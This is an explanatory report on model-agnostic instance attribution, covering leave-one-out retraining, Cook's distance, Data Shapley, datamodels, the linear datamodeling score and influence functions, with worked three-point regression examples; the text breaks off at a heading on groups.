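# Model-agnostic instance attribution: explaining neural networks by their influential training examples

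## What instance attribution is and what "model-agnostic" means

Instance attribution explains a machine-learning model's prediction by identifying the training data that most influenced it. An instance attribution method scores each training instance (each labelled photograph, sentence or table row that the model learned from) by its effect on the prediction, and the instances with the largest scores become the explanation. Researchers also call the subject training data attribution, influence analysis or data valuation. It grew out of work on linear regression, where statisticians wanted to find single observations that distort a fitted line, and it spread to neural networks in the late 2010s. People use it to find mislabelled or maliciously planted training data, and to work out why a model made a mistake.

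In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) applied a method called TracIn to a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, trained on 1.28 million labelled images from the ImageNet collection. The network had labelled a photograph of a microphone "band-aid". The researchers used TracIn to find the training images that had most strongly pushed the network towards the right answer, and saw that the microphone in the misclassified photograph was of a different style from the ones in those images. They suggested that adding more images like it might fix the error, a guess that nobody could have made from the photograph alone.

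### From training data to a prediction

*Influential Instances*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describes a learner as a function that takes training data and returns a model. For a decision tree, the learner is the algorithm that chooses which features to split on and at which values. For a neural network, it is the procedure that searches for good weights. Most explanation methods hold the trained model fixed and vary its inputs. Instance attribution instead examines how the model would differ if the learner had been given slightly different training data.

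A few terms recur in the literature. The parameters of a model are the numbers that training adjusts, which in a neural network are mostly the weights on its connections. The loss measures how badly the model does on one instance. The gradient is the vector that describes how the loss changes when each parameter changes slightly, and most neural networks learn by repeatedly adjusting their parameters a small amount in the opposite direction. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during training. An embedding is the vector a network uses to represent an input, usually the output of its last hidden layer.

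The explained instance is the input whose prediction we want to understand. Papers often call it the test instance, though Pruthi and colleagues point out that it need not come from a test set. We write $z_i$ for a training instance and $z$ for the explained instance, where each consists of an input and a label. An attribution method amounts to a function $\mathcal{I}(z_i, z)$ that returns one number for each pair.

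### Neighbouring kinds of explanation

Feature attribution scores the parts of an input. For the microphone error, one could cover patches of the photograph with grey squares, record how the prediction changes, and map the pixels that matter. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) compare this with data attribution and with component attribution, which scores neurons or layers. They argue that all three use the same techniques, namely perturbation, gradients and linear approximation. Covering a patch and deleting a training image are both perturbations, but deleting an image takes far more compute because it requires another training run, while covering a patch requires only one more pass through the finished model. The two methods also provide different information. A pixel map might show that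 the network relied on the head of the microphone, but not where the association with band-aids came from.

Other methods also explain with examples and are easily confused with instance attribution. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, separate them by how the example relates to the model. A prototype is an instance that represents a class or a whole dataset well, and most methods choose prototypes without using the model. A counterfactual example, when it comes from the training data, is the instance closest to the input for which the model predicts something else. It shows roughly where the model's decision boundary is, the line where its prediction changes. Unlike either of these, an influential instance explains why the boundary is there, because the boundary would be elsewhere if the model had been trained without that instance.

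### Outliers and influential instances

An outlier is an instance that lies far from the others in the dataset. An influential instance is one whose removal changes the trained model considerably. An instance is often both, which is why people confuse the two.

*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022), a survey of the field, reproduces a classic figure from robust statistics. A handful of points follow the line $y = 2x$, and one outlier sits at $x = 5$, $y = 1.2$, where the line would give $y = 10$. A least-squares fit to all the points tilts so far towards the outlier that it predicts every point poorly. If the extra point were instead at $x = 50$, $y = 100$, it would be much further from the rest but still on the line, so deleting it would change almost nothing. An instance's influence therefore depends on its label as well as its position.

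An instance's influence also depends on the learner. Molnar's chapter gives the example of asking ten people in the street what they earn. A single very rich respondent can raise the mean by almost any amount, but the median stays the same even if that person's income rises tenfold. Influential instances can also look ordinary. Most of the images that Pruthi and colleagues found to have helped with a given photograph shared its label.

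### Proponents, opponents and groups

Influence can be positive or negative, and papers differ on what each sign means. In this report, a training instance has positive influence if training on it lowers the loss on the explained instance. If the loss on the microphone photograph is 2.0 after training on everything and 2.3 after training without some image, that image has an influence of +0.3. Pruthi and colleagues call an instance with positive influence a proponent and one with negative influence an opponent. Earlier papers used "helpful" and "harmful", which sound like judgments of the data's quality. A correctly labeled image can easily be an opponent, for instance when the label on the explained instance is wrong.

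The choice of label therefore matters, and Hammoudeh and Lowd allow the explained instance to carry any label, true or false. A band-aid image that drew the network towards its mistake is an opponent if one computes the loss on the photograph with the label "microphone", but a proponent if one uses the network's actual answer, "band-aid". Papers' formulas also differ in how they treat the sign. The standard influence-function formula in Molnar's chapter measures how the loss on the explained instance changes when a training instance receives more weight, so helpful instances have negative values. The chapter's deletion measure takes an absolute difference, so it doesn't show whether an instance helped or hurt.

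Self-influence is the influence of a training instance on the model's loss on that same instance, $\mathcal{I}(z_i, z_i)$. Mislabelled examples tend to have high self-influence because little else in the data supports their wrong labels. Some researchers define memorisation as self-influence.

All of this concerns single instances, and single instances can mislead. Suppose that a training set contains two copies of one photograph. Deleting either copy changes almost nothing, because the other still does the work, so both look unimportant, while deleting the pair might change the prediction completely. Pruthi and colleagues count this against any score that imitates the deletion of one instance. More generally, Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the influence of a coherent group $G$ of related instances is often greater than the sum of its members' separate influences:

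$$|\mathcal{I}(G, z)| > \sum_{z_i \in G} |\mathcal{I}(z_i, z)|$$

They add that an instance's influence can change with the architecture, the training algorithm, the rest of the training set and even the random seed. An instance's score therefore applies only to one training set-up.

### Three claims of independence

Outside instance attribution, "model-agnostic" has a fairly settled meaning. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued that explanation methods should treat the model as a black box. Their method, LIME, makes many small changes to an input, collects the model's predictions and fits a simple model to them. A user can therefore replace a random forest with a neural network and keep the same kind of explanation. In *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, from an earlier edition of his textbook, Molnar writes that model-agnostic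 methods "cannot have access to model internals such as weights or structural information".

Many methods in this field fail that test, including most of the practical ones for large neural networks. Authors still call them "model-agnostic" or something similar, and they mean at least three different things by it.

The strongest claim is independence from the model class, which a method has if it only trains models and uses their predictions. Deleting an instance, retraining and comparing the results works for a random forest as well as for a neural network, and Hammoudeh and Lowd say that retraining methods in general have this independence. LIME's independence is different because LIME needs only a trained model's predictions, even if somebody else trained the model. Retraining also requires the training data and the learning algorithm, which a customer who can only query a company's model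 doesn't have.

Independence from the architecture is a weaker requirement. Gradients are available for neural networks of very different designs, so a formula written in gradients carries over from an image classifier to a language model, but not to a random forest. Molnar likewise notes that influence functions, which estimate the effect of deleting a training example from gradients and the curvature of the loss, work for logistic regression, neural networks and support vector machines, but not for tree-based models. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) points out that gradient-based methods also typically require access to the model's internals, which the black-box definition rules out.

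Independence from the input domain means that the same procedure can score photographs, text or rows of a table, because the gradients in these formulas are taken with respect to parameters, not pixels or words. Pruthi and colleagues ran TracIn on ImageNet photographs, California house prices and short encyclopedia texts. The explanations are easier to use for some kinds of data than for others. Most people can take in ten photographs at a glance, but Molnar remarks that a printout of the ten most influential rows of a table, with many features each, is not very useful.

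Once these claims are separated, the sources disagree mostly about wording. Molnar calls deletion model-agnostic and says more cautiously that influence functions suit "a broad class of models". Yet the same book's overview chapter, *Methods Overview*, lists influential instances among the techniques specific to neural networks. Pruthi and colleagues describe TracIn as "agnostic of architecture, domain and task", which is accurate under their stated condition that the model was trained by stochastic gradient descent or a variant. TracIn also needs checkpoints saved during training, so Poché and colleagues do not count methods of this type as strictly post hoc.

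*Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) uses "model-agnostic" most loosely, applying it to influence functions and to two kinds of similarity score. It describes the scores as independent of both the model and the input domain. But the attacker in its experiments knows the architecture and can read the learned embeddings, and each of the four models attacked needed its own feature vector. It is clearer to keep "model-agnostic" for methods that work with any model one can train and query, and to call a method "architecture-agnostic" when it works with any neural network whose gradients one can compute.

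### Families of methods

Finding the exact effect of one training instance on a multilayer network can be NP-complete in the worst case, which means that no fast general algorithm is known. In practice, people estimate the effect, and Hammoudeh and Lowd divide the methods into two classes. Retraining-based methods repeatedly train the model on different subsets of the data and compare the results. The simplest, leave-one-out retraining, omits one instance at a time. Gradient-based methods avoid repeated training and estimate influence from how closely the gradient of a training instance aligns with that of the explained instance. Some, such as influence functions, use only the final parameters, while others, such as TracIn, also use parameters from earlier in training.

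Retraining is direct because it makes the change that the question is about. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) states that retraining requires fitting many models, while gradient methods require computing gradients, estimating curvature and storing the results.

Recent papers mostly keep this division or refine it. *Concept Influence* (2026) places "empirical" and gradient-based approaches at the two ends of a spectrum. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) lists four families: influence functions, methods that average an instance's contribution over many subsets, methods that follow the course of training, and simulators that predict the result of retraining. None of these schemes has a separate class for methods that look up the training instances whose embeddings are closest to that of the explained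 instance.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) classifies methods by whether they use gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, or word overlap. All but the gradient methods assume that a training instance close to the explained one probably influenced it.

The assumption is open to doubt, and some researchers who use similarity do not make it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) retrieves the training data that a model represents as most similar to its output, but labels this "Similarity not causation" and makes no claim about influence. Schoenegger and Roth give another reason for caution. They compared twelve methods on seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks, and found that methods from different families agreed little in how they scored the training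 documents, with the amount of agreement depending on the task. However, similarity methods need little compute, and earlier studies had found them workable substitutes for gradient methods on some tasks, such as tracing a fact stated by a language model to the documents it came from.

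## Deleting an instance and retraining the model

Leave-one-out retraining compares a model trained on all the data with one trained without a given instance. Its two best-known measures come from linear regression and compare different aspects of the two models.

DFBETA compares parameters. If $\beta$ is the vector of weights after training on everything, and $\beta^{(-i)}$ is the vector after training without instance $i$, then

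$$\mathrm{DFBETA}_i = \beta - \beta^{(-i)}$$

Cook's distance, which the statistician R. Dennis Cook introduced for linear regression in 1977, compares predictions. One takes the change in the prediction for each of the $n$ training instances, squares it, adds up the squares and scales the sum:

$$D_i = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\hat{y}_j - \hat{y}_j^{(-i)}\right)^2}{p \cdot \mathrm{MSE}}$$

Here $\hat{y}_j$ is the full model's prediction for instance $j$, $\hat{y}_j^{(-i)}$ is the prediction of the model trained without instance $i$, $p$ is the number of features, and MSE is the full model's mean squared error. The denominator is the same for every deleted instance, so it does not affect the ranking.

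DFBETA needs parameters. As Molnar points out in *Influential Instances*, that rules out decision trees and random forests. Neural networks do have weights, but a difference between two sets of them is hard to interpret, because reordering a network's hidden units changes the weights and leaves every prediction as it was. Cook's distance doesn't need parameters, but its denominator makes little sense for a classifier. If we drop the denominator and look at one prediction at a time, we get the general measure, which is the prediction with the instance minus the prediction without it:

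$$\Delta_i = \hat{y} - \hat{y}^{(-i)}$$

This measure is model-agnostic. The loss can take the place of the prediction. To keep the convention that positive influence lowers the loss, one then subtracts in the other order, as Hammoudeh and Lowd do:

$$\mathcal{I}(z_i, z) = L\left(z; \theta^{(-i)}\right) - L(z; \theta)$$

(Their survey gives the name "Cook's distance" to the difference in parameters, so it is worth checking which quantity a paper means.)

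### An example with three points

This example uses the model $y = \theta x$, a line through the origin with one parameter. The loss on a point is half the squared error, $\frac{1}{2}(y - \theta x)^2$. The training points are (1, 2) and (2, 4), which lie on the line $y = 2x$, and (5, 1.2), which is an outlier. The instance to be explained is (3, 6), which also lies on $y = 2x$.

The best slope for this model is $\theta = \sum xy / \sum x^2 = 16/30 = 0.533$. The prediction at $x = 3$ is therefore 1.6, below the correct value of 6, and the loss is $\frac{1}{2} \times 4.4^2 = 9.68$. Deleting each point in turn and refitting gives the following results.

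| Deleted point | Slope | DFBETA | Prediction at x = 3 | Loss on (3, 6) | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.533 | | 1.60 | 9.68 | |
| (1, 2) | 0.483 | +0.051 | 1.45 | 10.36 | +0.68 |
| (2, 4) | 0.308 | +0.226 | 0.92 | 12.89 | +3.21 |
| (5, 1.2) | 2.000 | −1.467 | 6.00 | 0 | −9.68 |

The first two points are proponents and the outlier is an opponent. The point (2, 4) matters more than (1, 2), although both lie on the same line, because a point further from the origin has more effect on the slope. The three Cook's distances are about 0.01, 0.24 and 10, with the mean squared error computed by dividing by $n - p = 2$, as is usual in regression. They rank the points in the same order but don't show whether a point helped or hurt.

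### Penguins

Molnar's example in *Influential Instances* uses a model without weights, a random forest that predicts a penguin's sex from its body measurements. Molnar trained the forest once on all 222 training instances and then 222 more times, omitting a different penguin each time. A penguin's influence was the average absolute change in the predicted probability of "female" over the whole dataset. The largest influence was about 0.012, meaning that deleting that one penguin changed the predictions by an average of about 1.2 percentage points.

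Molnar then fitted a decision tree that predicts an instance's influence from its features, to find out what the influential penguins had in common. The tree was at most two splits deep and describes the influence scores only roughly. It showed that penguins with deep bills had the most influence. For one chosen prediction, the influential penguins had deep bills and a high body mass. To find errors in the data, Molnar recommends checking individual instances, starting with the most influential, because measurement errors in those do the most damage.

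### Cost and near-duplicates

Scoring $n$ instances this way takes $n + 1$ training runs. Molnar calculates that for a model that takes a day to train and has 1,000 training instances, this would take almost three years on one machine. The runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel, and the resulting models can be stored and used to explain further predictions without more training. But 1,000 instances is tiny by current standards. Training a network twice on the same data also gives somewhat different models, so each deletion needs repeating. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimate that measuring influence with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ takes about $1/\sigma^2$ runs per instance. For 50,000 instances and $\sigma = 0.1$, that is five million runs.

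Near-duplicates mask each other's influence, and more computing power would not fix this. Suppose the three-point dataset contains the outlier (5, 1.2) twice. The slope falls to 0.4 and the loss on (3, 6) rises to 11.52. Deleting one copy lowers the loss to 9.68, so each copy has an influence of −1.84. Deleting both lowers it to 0, so the pair has an influence of −11.52. The outlier had an influence of −9.68 when it appeared only once. Duplicating it makes each copy look about a fifth as harmful, even though the pair does more harm than the single outlier did.

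Exact leave-one-out scores correctly measure the effect of removing one instance, but only when all the others stay in the training set. Several methods instead measure what an instance adds to many training sets with different compositions.

### Subsampling and memorisation

Feldman and Zhang train each model on a random 70% of the data. Every instance is then in some of the training sets and missing from the others. To score training instance $i$ on an explained instance with input $x$ and label $y$, they compare how often the two groups of models get it right:

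$$\widehat{\mathrm{infl}}(i, z) = \Pr_k\left[h_k(x) = y \mid i \in I_k\right] - \Pr_k\left[h_k(x) = y \mid i \notin I_k\right]$$

where $h_k$ is the $k$-th model and $I_k$ is the set of instances it learned from. The saving comes from reuse, since each model provides evidence about all the training instances at once. The number of models depends on the precision one wants and not on the size of the dataset. Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 models for ImageNet and 4,000 each for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). With 2,000 models, their error bound works out at a standard deviation of about 0.05. Leave-one-out retraining on ImageNet's 1.28 million images would need on the order of 500 million models for the same precision.

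The 70% subset size is a compromise. Larger subsets resemble the full training set more closely, but fewer models are then trained without a given instance. Random subsets also reduce the problem of duplicates. An instance's duplicate is absent about 30% of the time, so if either copy is enough to get a prediction right, each copy's estimated effect is about 30% of their joint effect.

This approach still doesn't work for larger groups. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the share of subsets containing all of a group, or none of it, shrinks geometrically as the group grows. About 180 of 2,000 models would lack both members of a pair, but every training set would almost certainly include at least one member of a group of ten.

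Feldman and Zhang used the scores to test a theory about memorisation. They measure memorisation by self-influence, which here means how much more likely a model is to label a training instance correctly when it has been trained on that instance. The theory is that data have a long tail of rare kinds of example, and that a model must memorise the few examples of each kind in its training set to do well on similar ones later. About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. The images with scores near 1 looked atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled.

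The theory also predicts that individual memorised images strongly affect accuracy on individual test images. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, involving 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 depended this strongly on only one training image. When they removed the training images in such pairs from CIFAR-100 and retrained, overall test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, but accuracy on the test images in the pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. This is good evidence that the scores identify real dependence, because it comes from new training runs.

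Repetition in the data explains part of the effect. Where the influence was above 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs. However, more than 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of those showed similar-looking things in separate photographs.

Feldman and Zhang rightly call their estimator "completely model-agnostic", but they also tried a shortcut that is not. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its embeddings, and retrained only the last layer on each subset, which was 720 times faster. This method found 38 training images with memorisation above 0.25, while full retraining had found 18,099. Most of the high-influence pairs it produced showed no visual similarity. The embeddings already carried the effect of every training image, including those left out of the subsets used to retrain the last layer.

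### Data Shapley

A 70% subset is an arbitrary choice, and an instance might matter more when data are scarce. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, average over subsets of every size. They borrow the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit among players, and treat the training instances as the players. Let $V(S)$ be the performance of a model trained on the subset $S$ of the training data $D$. The Data Shapley value of instance $i$ is

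$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

The numerator is the performance gained by adding instance $i$ to the subset $S$. The binomial coefficient counts the subsets of the same size as $S$, so the formula averages the gain within each size and then across sizes. Performance usually means accuracy on a test set, but to explain a single prediction, one can use the negative of the loss on that prediction.

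In the three-point example, if the model with no training data has a slope of 0, its loss on (3, 6) is 18. The Shapley values are then 6.40 for (1, 2), 7.67 for (2, 4) and −5.75 for the outlier. Leave-one-out retraining gave (1, 2) only 0.68. The values differ because (1, 2) alone is enough to fit the correct slope, but in the full dataset (2, 4) already provides most of the evidence for that slope. If either of two duplicates is enough, each gets half of the credit under Shapley values.

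Ghorbani and Zou justify the formula by three fairness conditions: an instance that never changes performance should get zero, two instances that always contribute equally should get the same value, and values for separate test points should add up. Hammoudeh and Lowd list leave-one-out among the measures that satisfy all three, so Ghorbani and Zou aren't quite right to state that leave-one-out scores fail these conditions and that only the Shapley value meets them, up to a constant. A further condition sets the Shapley value apart: the values of all the instances sum to the whole gain from training. In the example, the Shapley values sum to 8.32, the fall in loss from 18 to 9.68, whereas the leave-one-out scores sum to −5.79.

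The exact formula needs a model for each of the $2^n$ subsets. Ghorbani and Zou approximate it by shuffling the training data, adding the instances one at a time, retraining after each addition and recording the change in performance. They repeat this with new shuffles and average the results. They stop each shuffle once performance is close to that of the full model, because they expect later instances to add very little. On datasets of 4 to 14 points, which are small enough to compute the exact values, the correlation between the approximate and exact values was 98.4% to 99.5%. Hammoudeh and Lowd say that about $n$ shuffles are usually needed. Without early stopping, that means on the order of $n^2$ training runs, or a million for 1,000 instances.

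The experiments are therefore small. Ghorbani and Zou flipped some of the labels in three training sets of 1,000 to 3,000 instances, then checked the instances in order, lowest value first. They found the wrong labels sooner this way than with leave-one-out scores. Those scores did reasonably well for a logistic regression, but hardly better than random inspection for a naive Bayes spam filter and a small image network. According to *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024), people increasingly treat Data Shapley as a standard tool for judging data quality, particularly in healthcare.

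One of Ghorbani and Zou's side experiments shows how much the values depend on the model. They valued the data from 22 British health centres for predicting ten cancers, using three kinds of model. The procedure worked with all three, but the values often disagreed. The rank correlation between the centres' values averaged about 0.5 for logistic regression and a random forest, and 0.32 for logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour classifier.

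Researchers also disagree about whether every subset size should get equal weight, as in the Shapley value, and Hammoudeh and Lowd describe two alternatives. Beta Shapley gives more weight to small subsets because training noise affects estimates from large ones more. The Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight. Since most subsets contain about half of the data, it mostly measures what an instance adds to a training set of that size. Its rankings are provably more robust to training noise than the Shapley value's.

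### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, treat attribution as a regression problem. They fix one instance to explain and train many models on random subsets of the data. For each model, they record its output on the explained instance and a vector $\mathbf{1}_S$ of ones and zeros that marks which instances were in its training set. They then fit a linear function, called the datamodel, that predicts the output from the vector. The weight it assigns to a training instance is that instance's score.

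The output they chose is the margin, the network's raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for any other class. It carries more information than a record of right and wrong answers. With $f(S_j)$ for the margin after training on the subset $S_j$, the weights $w$ minimise

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(w^\top \mathbf{1}_{S_j} - f(S_j)\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

The last term pushes most of the weights to zero, which fits the expectation that a prediction depends on few training instances. Without this term, a datamodel fitted to 300,000 trained networks predicted new outcomes worse than one fitted to 10,000 with a well-chosen $\lambda$.

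Those numbers are typical of the method. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and another 1.5 million on random tenths. They also trained 150,000 networks on random halves of a collection of satellite images. This was possible because one CIFAR-10 network took 17 seconds to train, so a machine with eight GPUs could train 40,000 a day. The same networks can be reused to explain every instance, and only the regression has to be repeated.

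The linear fit was surprisingly accurate. On new random subsets, the predicted margins correlated with the true average margins at more than 0.99. Ilyas and colleagues also removed between 10 and 1,280 images chosen for their apparent importance to a test image, retrained, and compared the change in margin with the sum of those images' weights in the linear fit. The rank correlation was 0.98 for CIFAR-10 and 0.94 for the satellite images.

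They then searched for the smallest set of training images whose removal would make the network misclassify a given test image. For about half of the CIFAR-10 test images they examined, removing 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images was enough. For a fifth of them, removing fewer than 40 was enough, while the best competing method needed to remove more than 600. Retraining confirmed the misclassification in over 90% of the 300 cases. Leave-one-out scores could not have shown this directly, because each one measures the effect of removing a single image.

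Datamodels, the subsampling estimator and Data Shapley all describe a training procedure. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, distinguish the average behaviour of newly trained models from how one particular model would have turned out on different data. Someone who wants to know why a deployed network made a mistake is usually asking about that network, and averages over thousands of networks produced by the same procedure help explain the mistake only to the extent that those networks behave alike.

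### The linear datamodeling score

Datamodels also led to a common yardstick for attribution methods. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, argue that scores are useful to the extent that they predict what would happen if the training data changed. Most methods treat the influence of a group as the sum of its members' scores, so one can turn any set of scores $\tau_i$ into a prediction by adding up the scores of the instances in a subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these sums and the true outputs. To compute it for an explained instance $z$:

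1. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output $f(z; \theta(S_j))$.
3. Add up the attribution scores of the instances in each subset.
4. Compute the Spearman rank correlation $\rho$ between the two lists:

$$\mathrm{LDS}(\tau, z) = \rho\left(\left\{f(z; \theta(S_j))\right\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \left\{\textstyle\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i\right\}_{j=1}^{m}\right)$$

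A method's score is the average over many explained instances. A value of 1 means that ordering the subsets by their sums gives exactly the right order, and 0 means that this order is uncorrelated with the right one.

In the three-point example, the leave-one-out scores of (1, 2) and (2, 4) sum to 3.89. Replacing (1, 2) with the outlier changes the sum to −6.47, and replacing (2, 4) instead changes it to −9.00. The losses after training on these pairs are 0, 10.36 and 12.89, in the same order. The higher the sum, the lower the loss, so the evaluation score is 1 when the output is minus the loss. This result was guaranteed because the leave-one-out scores came from the same three models. A real test uses subsets that were not used to compute the scores.

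Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 models are enough to estimate the linear datamodeling score, far fewer than it takes to fit a datamodel. They describe datamodels as a kind of "oracle", since fitting one means optimising for this score, which usually takes a prohibitive amount of compute. The score reflects only whether the predictions are in the right order, so a method can do well and still misjudge the size of every effect. It also depends on how much data is left out. Ilyas and Engstrom obtained nearly perfect scores when they dropped a random 1% of the data and lower ones at 20%, because a linear approximation around the full training set becomes less accurate as more data is removed.

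### Surrogates for interactions

A sum of scores cannot represent interactions between training examples. For example, if either of two duplicates is enough for a correct prediction, no pair of fixed weights gives the right answer for one copy, for both and for neither. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) replaces the linear function with kernel regression. This surrogate predicts the outcome for a new subset from the outcomes for subsets already tried, giving more weight to those that differ from the new one in fewer members. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the surrogate's residual error from 4.4 to 1.0.

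The linear datamodeling score improved less evenly. It rose from 0.44 to 0.52 for a small language model that learned a quadratic formula in modular arithmetic, and from 0.76 to 0.80 for a set of robot tasks, where the linear surrogate already worked well. Most of these experiments attribute behaviour to at most a few hundred items, either whole training tasks or examples in a prompt, so it is unclear how much the method would gain with 50,000 separate images. Zhang and colleagues also avoid retraining by estimating the outcomes from gradients, which means the method is no longer model-agnostic. To obtain one score per item, they average the surrogate's predictions over random subsets that contain the item, so the explanation omits the interactions that the surrogate captured.

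They also proved that when interactions are negligible, the weights of a linear surrogate approximately equal the scores from influence functions, which estimate the effect of a deletion without retraining. In a small two-class problem of this kind, the surrogate's weights had a correlation of 0.98 with true leave-one-out scores, and the influence function scores had a correlation of 0.97.

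## Estimating the effect of deletion with influence functions

Retraining methods measure the effect of deleting a training example by removing it and training the model again. An influence function estimates the same effect from a single trained model. Frank Hampel introduced the idea into robust statistics in 1974, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to neural networks.

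When the training loss is an average over $n$ instances, each has a weight of $1/n$, and deleting one lowers its weight to zero. Because the weight can change smoothly, the method can calculate how fast the trained parameters start to move as it changes. It then assumes that they keep moving at the same rate until the weight reaches zero.

### The derivation

Let $\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the average loss on the training data. If instance $z_i$ receives extra weight $\epsilon$, the best parameters become

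$$\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_{\theta'} \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} L(z_j;\theta') + \epsilon L(z_i;\theta')\right]$$

The derivation then takes four steps.

1. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \nabla L(z_j;\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z_i;\theta_\epsilon) = 0$.
2. Differentiate this equation with respect to $\epsilon$ and then set $\epsilon$ to 0. The result is $H \frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z_i;\theta) = 0$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how the loss curves around $\theta$.
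3. Solve for the rate at which the parameters move: $\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i;\theta)$.
4. Apply the chain rule to get the rate at which the loss on the explained instance changes: $\frac{dL(z;\theta_\epsilon)}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla L(z;\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z_i;\theta)$.

Deleting $z_i$ corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the estimated influence is

$$\hat{\mathcal{I}}(z_i, z) = \frac{1}{n}\nabla L(z;\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i;\theta)$$

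The two minus signs cancel, so proponents have positive values. Koh and Liang's own formula stops at step 4 and has the opposite sign.

Step 3 requires an invertible Hessian. Koh and Liang ensure this by assuming that the average loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, derive the same formula from the implicit function theorem and point out that a local minimum is enough if the Hessian there is invertible.

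The gradient $\nabla L(z_i;\theta)$ in the formula represents the pull of the training instance $z_i$ on the parameters. At the minimum, the gradients of all the instances sum to zero, so deleting an instance with a nonzero gradient shifts the minimum. An instance that the model fits perfectly has a gradient of zero, so its estimated influence is also zero, even if the model fits it only because it was in the training set.

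The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a change in the parameters. A small pull moves the parameters a long way where the loss is nearly flat, but much less where it curves steeply, because there the other instances hold them in place. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points. The gradient $\nabla L(z;\theta)$ then converts the change in the parameters into a change in the loss on the explained instance.

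The same derivation covers edits to an instance, such as correcting its label. Moving the weight from the old version $z_i$ to the new version $\tilde{z}_i$ changes the parameters by approximately $-\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\left(\nabla L(\tilde{z}_i;\theta) - \nabla L(z_i;\theta)\right)$. The edit need not be small, so it can replace a word or switch a class.

### The three-point example again

In the example with the model $y = \theta x$, the fitted slope is 0.533. The second derivative of each point's loss is $x^2$, so the Hessian is the average of 1, 4 and 25, which is 10. The gradient of each point's loss is $-x(y - \theta x)$, which is 7.33 for the outlier (5, 1.2). The estimated change in slope from deleting the outlier is $\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{7.33}{10} = 0.244$, so the estimated slope after deletion is 0.778. Refitting the model without the outlier gives a slope of 2.

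| Deleted point | Estimated slope | True slope | Leverage | Estimated influence on (3, 6) | True influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.484 | 0.483 | 0.033 | +0.65 | +0.68 |
| (2, 4) | 0.338 | 0.308 | 0.133 | +2.58 | +3.21 |
| (5, 1.2) | 0.778 | 2.000 | 0.833 | −3.23 | −9.68 |

The estimates have the right signs and put the points in the right order. The estimates for (1, 2) are almost exact. But the outlier appears only 1.25 times as influential as (2, 4), when it is actually three times as influential. The estimated influences also sum to zero, apart from rounding. This happens whenever the parameters are at a minimum, because the gradients of the training instances then cancel.

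The size of the error depends on a point's leverage, a measure from regression of how much a point's position lets it control the fit. In this model, the leverage of point $i$ is $h_i = x_i^2 / \sum_j x_j^2$. Write $r_i = y_i - \theta x_i$ for the point's residual. Refitting without the point changes the slope by exactly

$$\theta^{(-i)} - \theta = \frac{-x_i r_i}{\sum_j x_j^2 - x_i^2}$$

while the influence function gives $-x_i r_i / \sum_j x_j^2$. Dividing the second expression by the first leaves

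$$\frac{\text{estimated change}}{\text{true change}} = 1 - h_i$$

The outlier has a leverage of 25/30, so the influence function estimates only a sixth of the effect that deleting it has on the slope. The estimate is too small because the Hessian still includes the outlier, as if the point continued to constrain the line after its removal.

The same relation holds in least squares with any number of features. The leverages sum to the number of parameters, so with 10 parameters and 10,000 instances, the average leverage is 0.001 and the estimates for most points are nearly exact. As the number of parameters approaches the number of instances, the average leverage approaches one and the estimates become much too small.

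### Groups

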